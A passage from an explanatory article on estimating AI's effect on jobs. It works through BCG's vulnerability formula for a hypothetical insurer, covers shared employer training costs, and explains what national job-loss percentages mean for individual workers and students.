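Employers could also share the cost of training. The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, a program Katz and colleagues reviewed, is an association of employers and unions that designs courses around employers' requests. Its participants earned at least 27% more than the control group in the second year. The courses last only two to eight weeks, so they can't replace years of practice. But if employers jointly paid for longer apprenticeships, a company that lost a trainee could hire another whose training it had helped fund.

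### Applying the three steps in one company

An employer can apply BCG's three steps to its own roles with better data than BCG had. Take an invented insurer with 250 employees.

| Role | Staff | Work AI could do | Effect of AI | Can demand grow? | Vulnerable jobs by BCG's formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call center representative | 100 | 50% | Replaces | No | 50 |
| Sales assistant | 40 | 60% | Replaces | Yes | 12 to 24 |
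| Claims negotiator | 60 | 45% | Assists | No | 0 |
| Property inspector | 50 | 15% | Not assessed (below 40%) | Not assessed | 0 |

The formula gives 62 to 74 vulnerable jobs, or 25% to 30% of the staff. The national range of 10% to 15% would have given 25 to 38 jobs. Neither result is a good target for cuts, because the insurer hasn't yet tested any of the inputs.

To test the 50% figure for the call center, the insurer could ask representatives to record how long each kind of call takes, then run AI on last month's calls. AI might resolve half of those calls correctly, but they could account for only 30% of staff time if most of them are short.

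The insurer could then test whether AI can replace people by having it answer a tenth of real callers for three months. Suppose checking the AI and fixing its mistakes would take 10% of staff time if it answered every caller. The net saving would then be 20%, or 20 jobs instead of 50. If a quarter of the representatives leave every year, the insurer can cut those 20 jobs within a year without layoffs by replacing only 5 of the 25 who leave. It gives up some savings while it waits for the test, but it avoids cuts that it might have to reverse.

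When planning for its sales assistants, the insurer should look at its own customers rather than the price elasticity of the whole industry. If 300 small businesses asked for a quote last year and never got one, faster quotes could bring in new business. A single company can also grow by taking customers from competitors, which a whole industry can't do. If the insurer's sales agents usually start as assistants, it should keep some assistant jobs open even if AI could do most of the work.

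### One worker's career

A worker can't work out her own risk from BCG's national percentages, because it depends heavily on her employer and her experience. The 10% to 15% figure is an average across roles, including some for which the formula gives zero, such as lab technician, and others for which it gives more than 40%. A 40% loss of call center jobs could mean that every call center cuts two people in five, or that 40% of equally large call centers close and the rest keep everyone, so 40% isn't each representative's chance of losing her job.

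For a student choosing a career, the number of openings matters more than the number of jobs. If a role with 100,000 jobs shrinks by 5% in a year and 15% of its workers leave, it still has about 10,000 openings that year. A growing role may have none for beginners if employers want only experienced people. The student's career may also last forty years, far beyond the period BCG considered, so she needs to know how easily she could use her training in another occupation.
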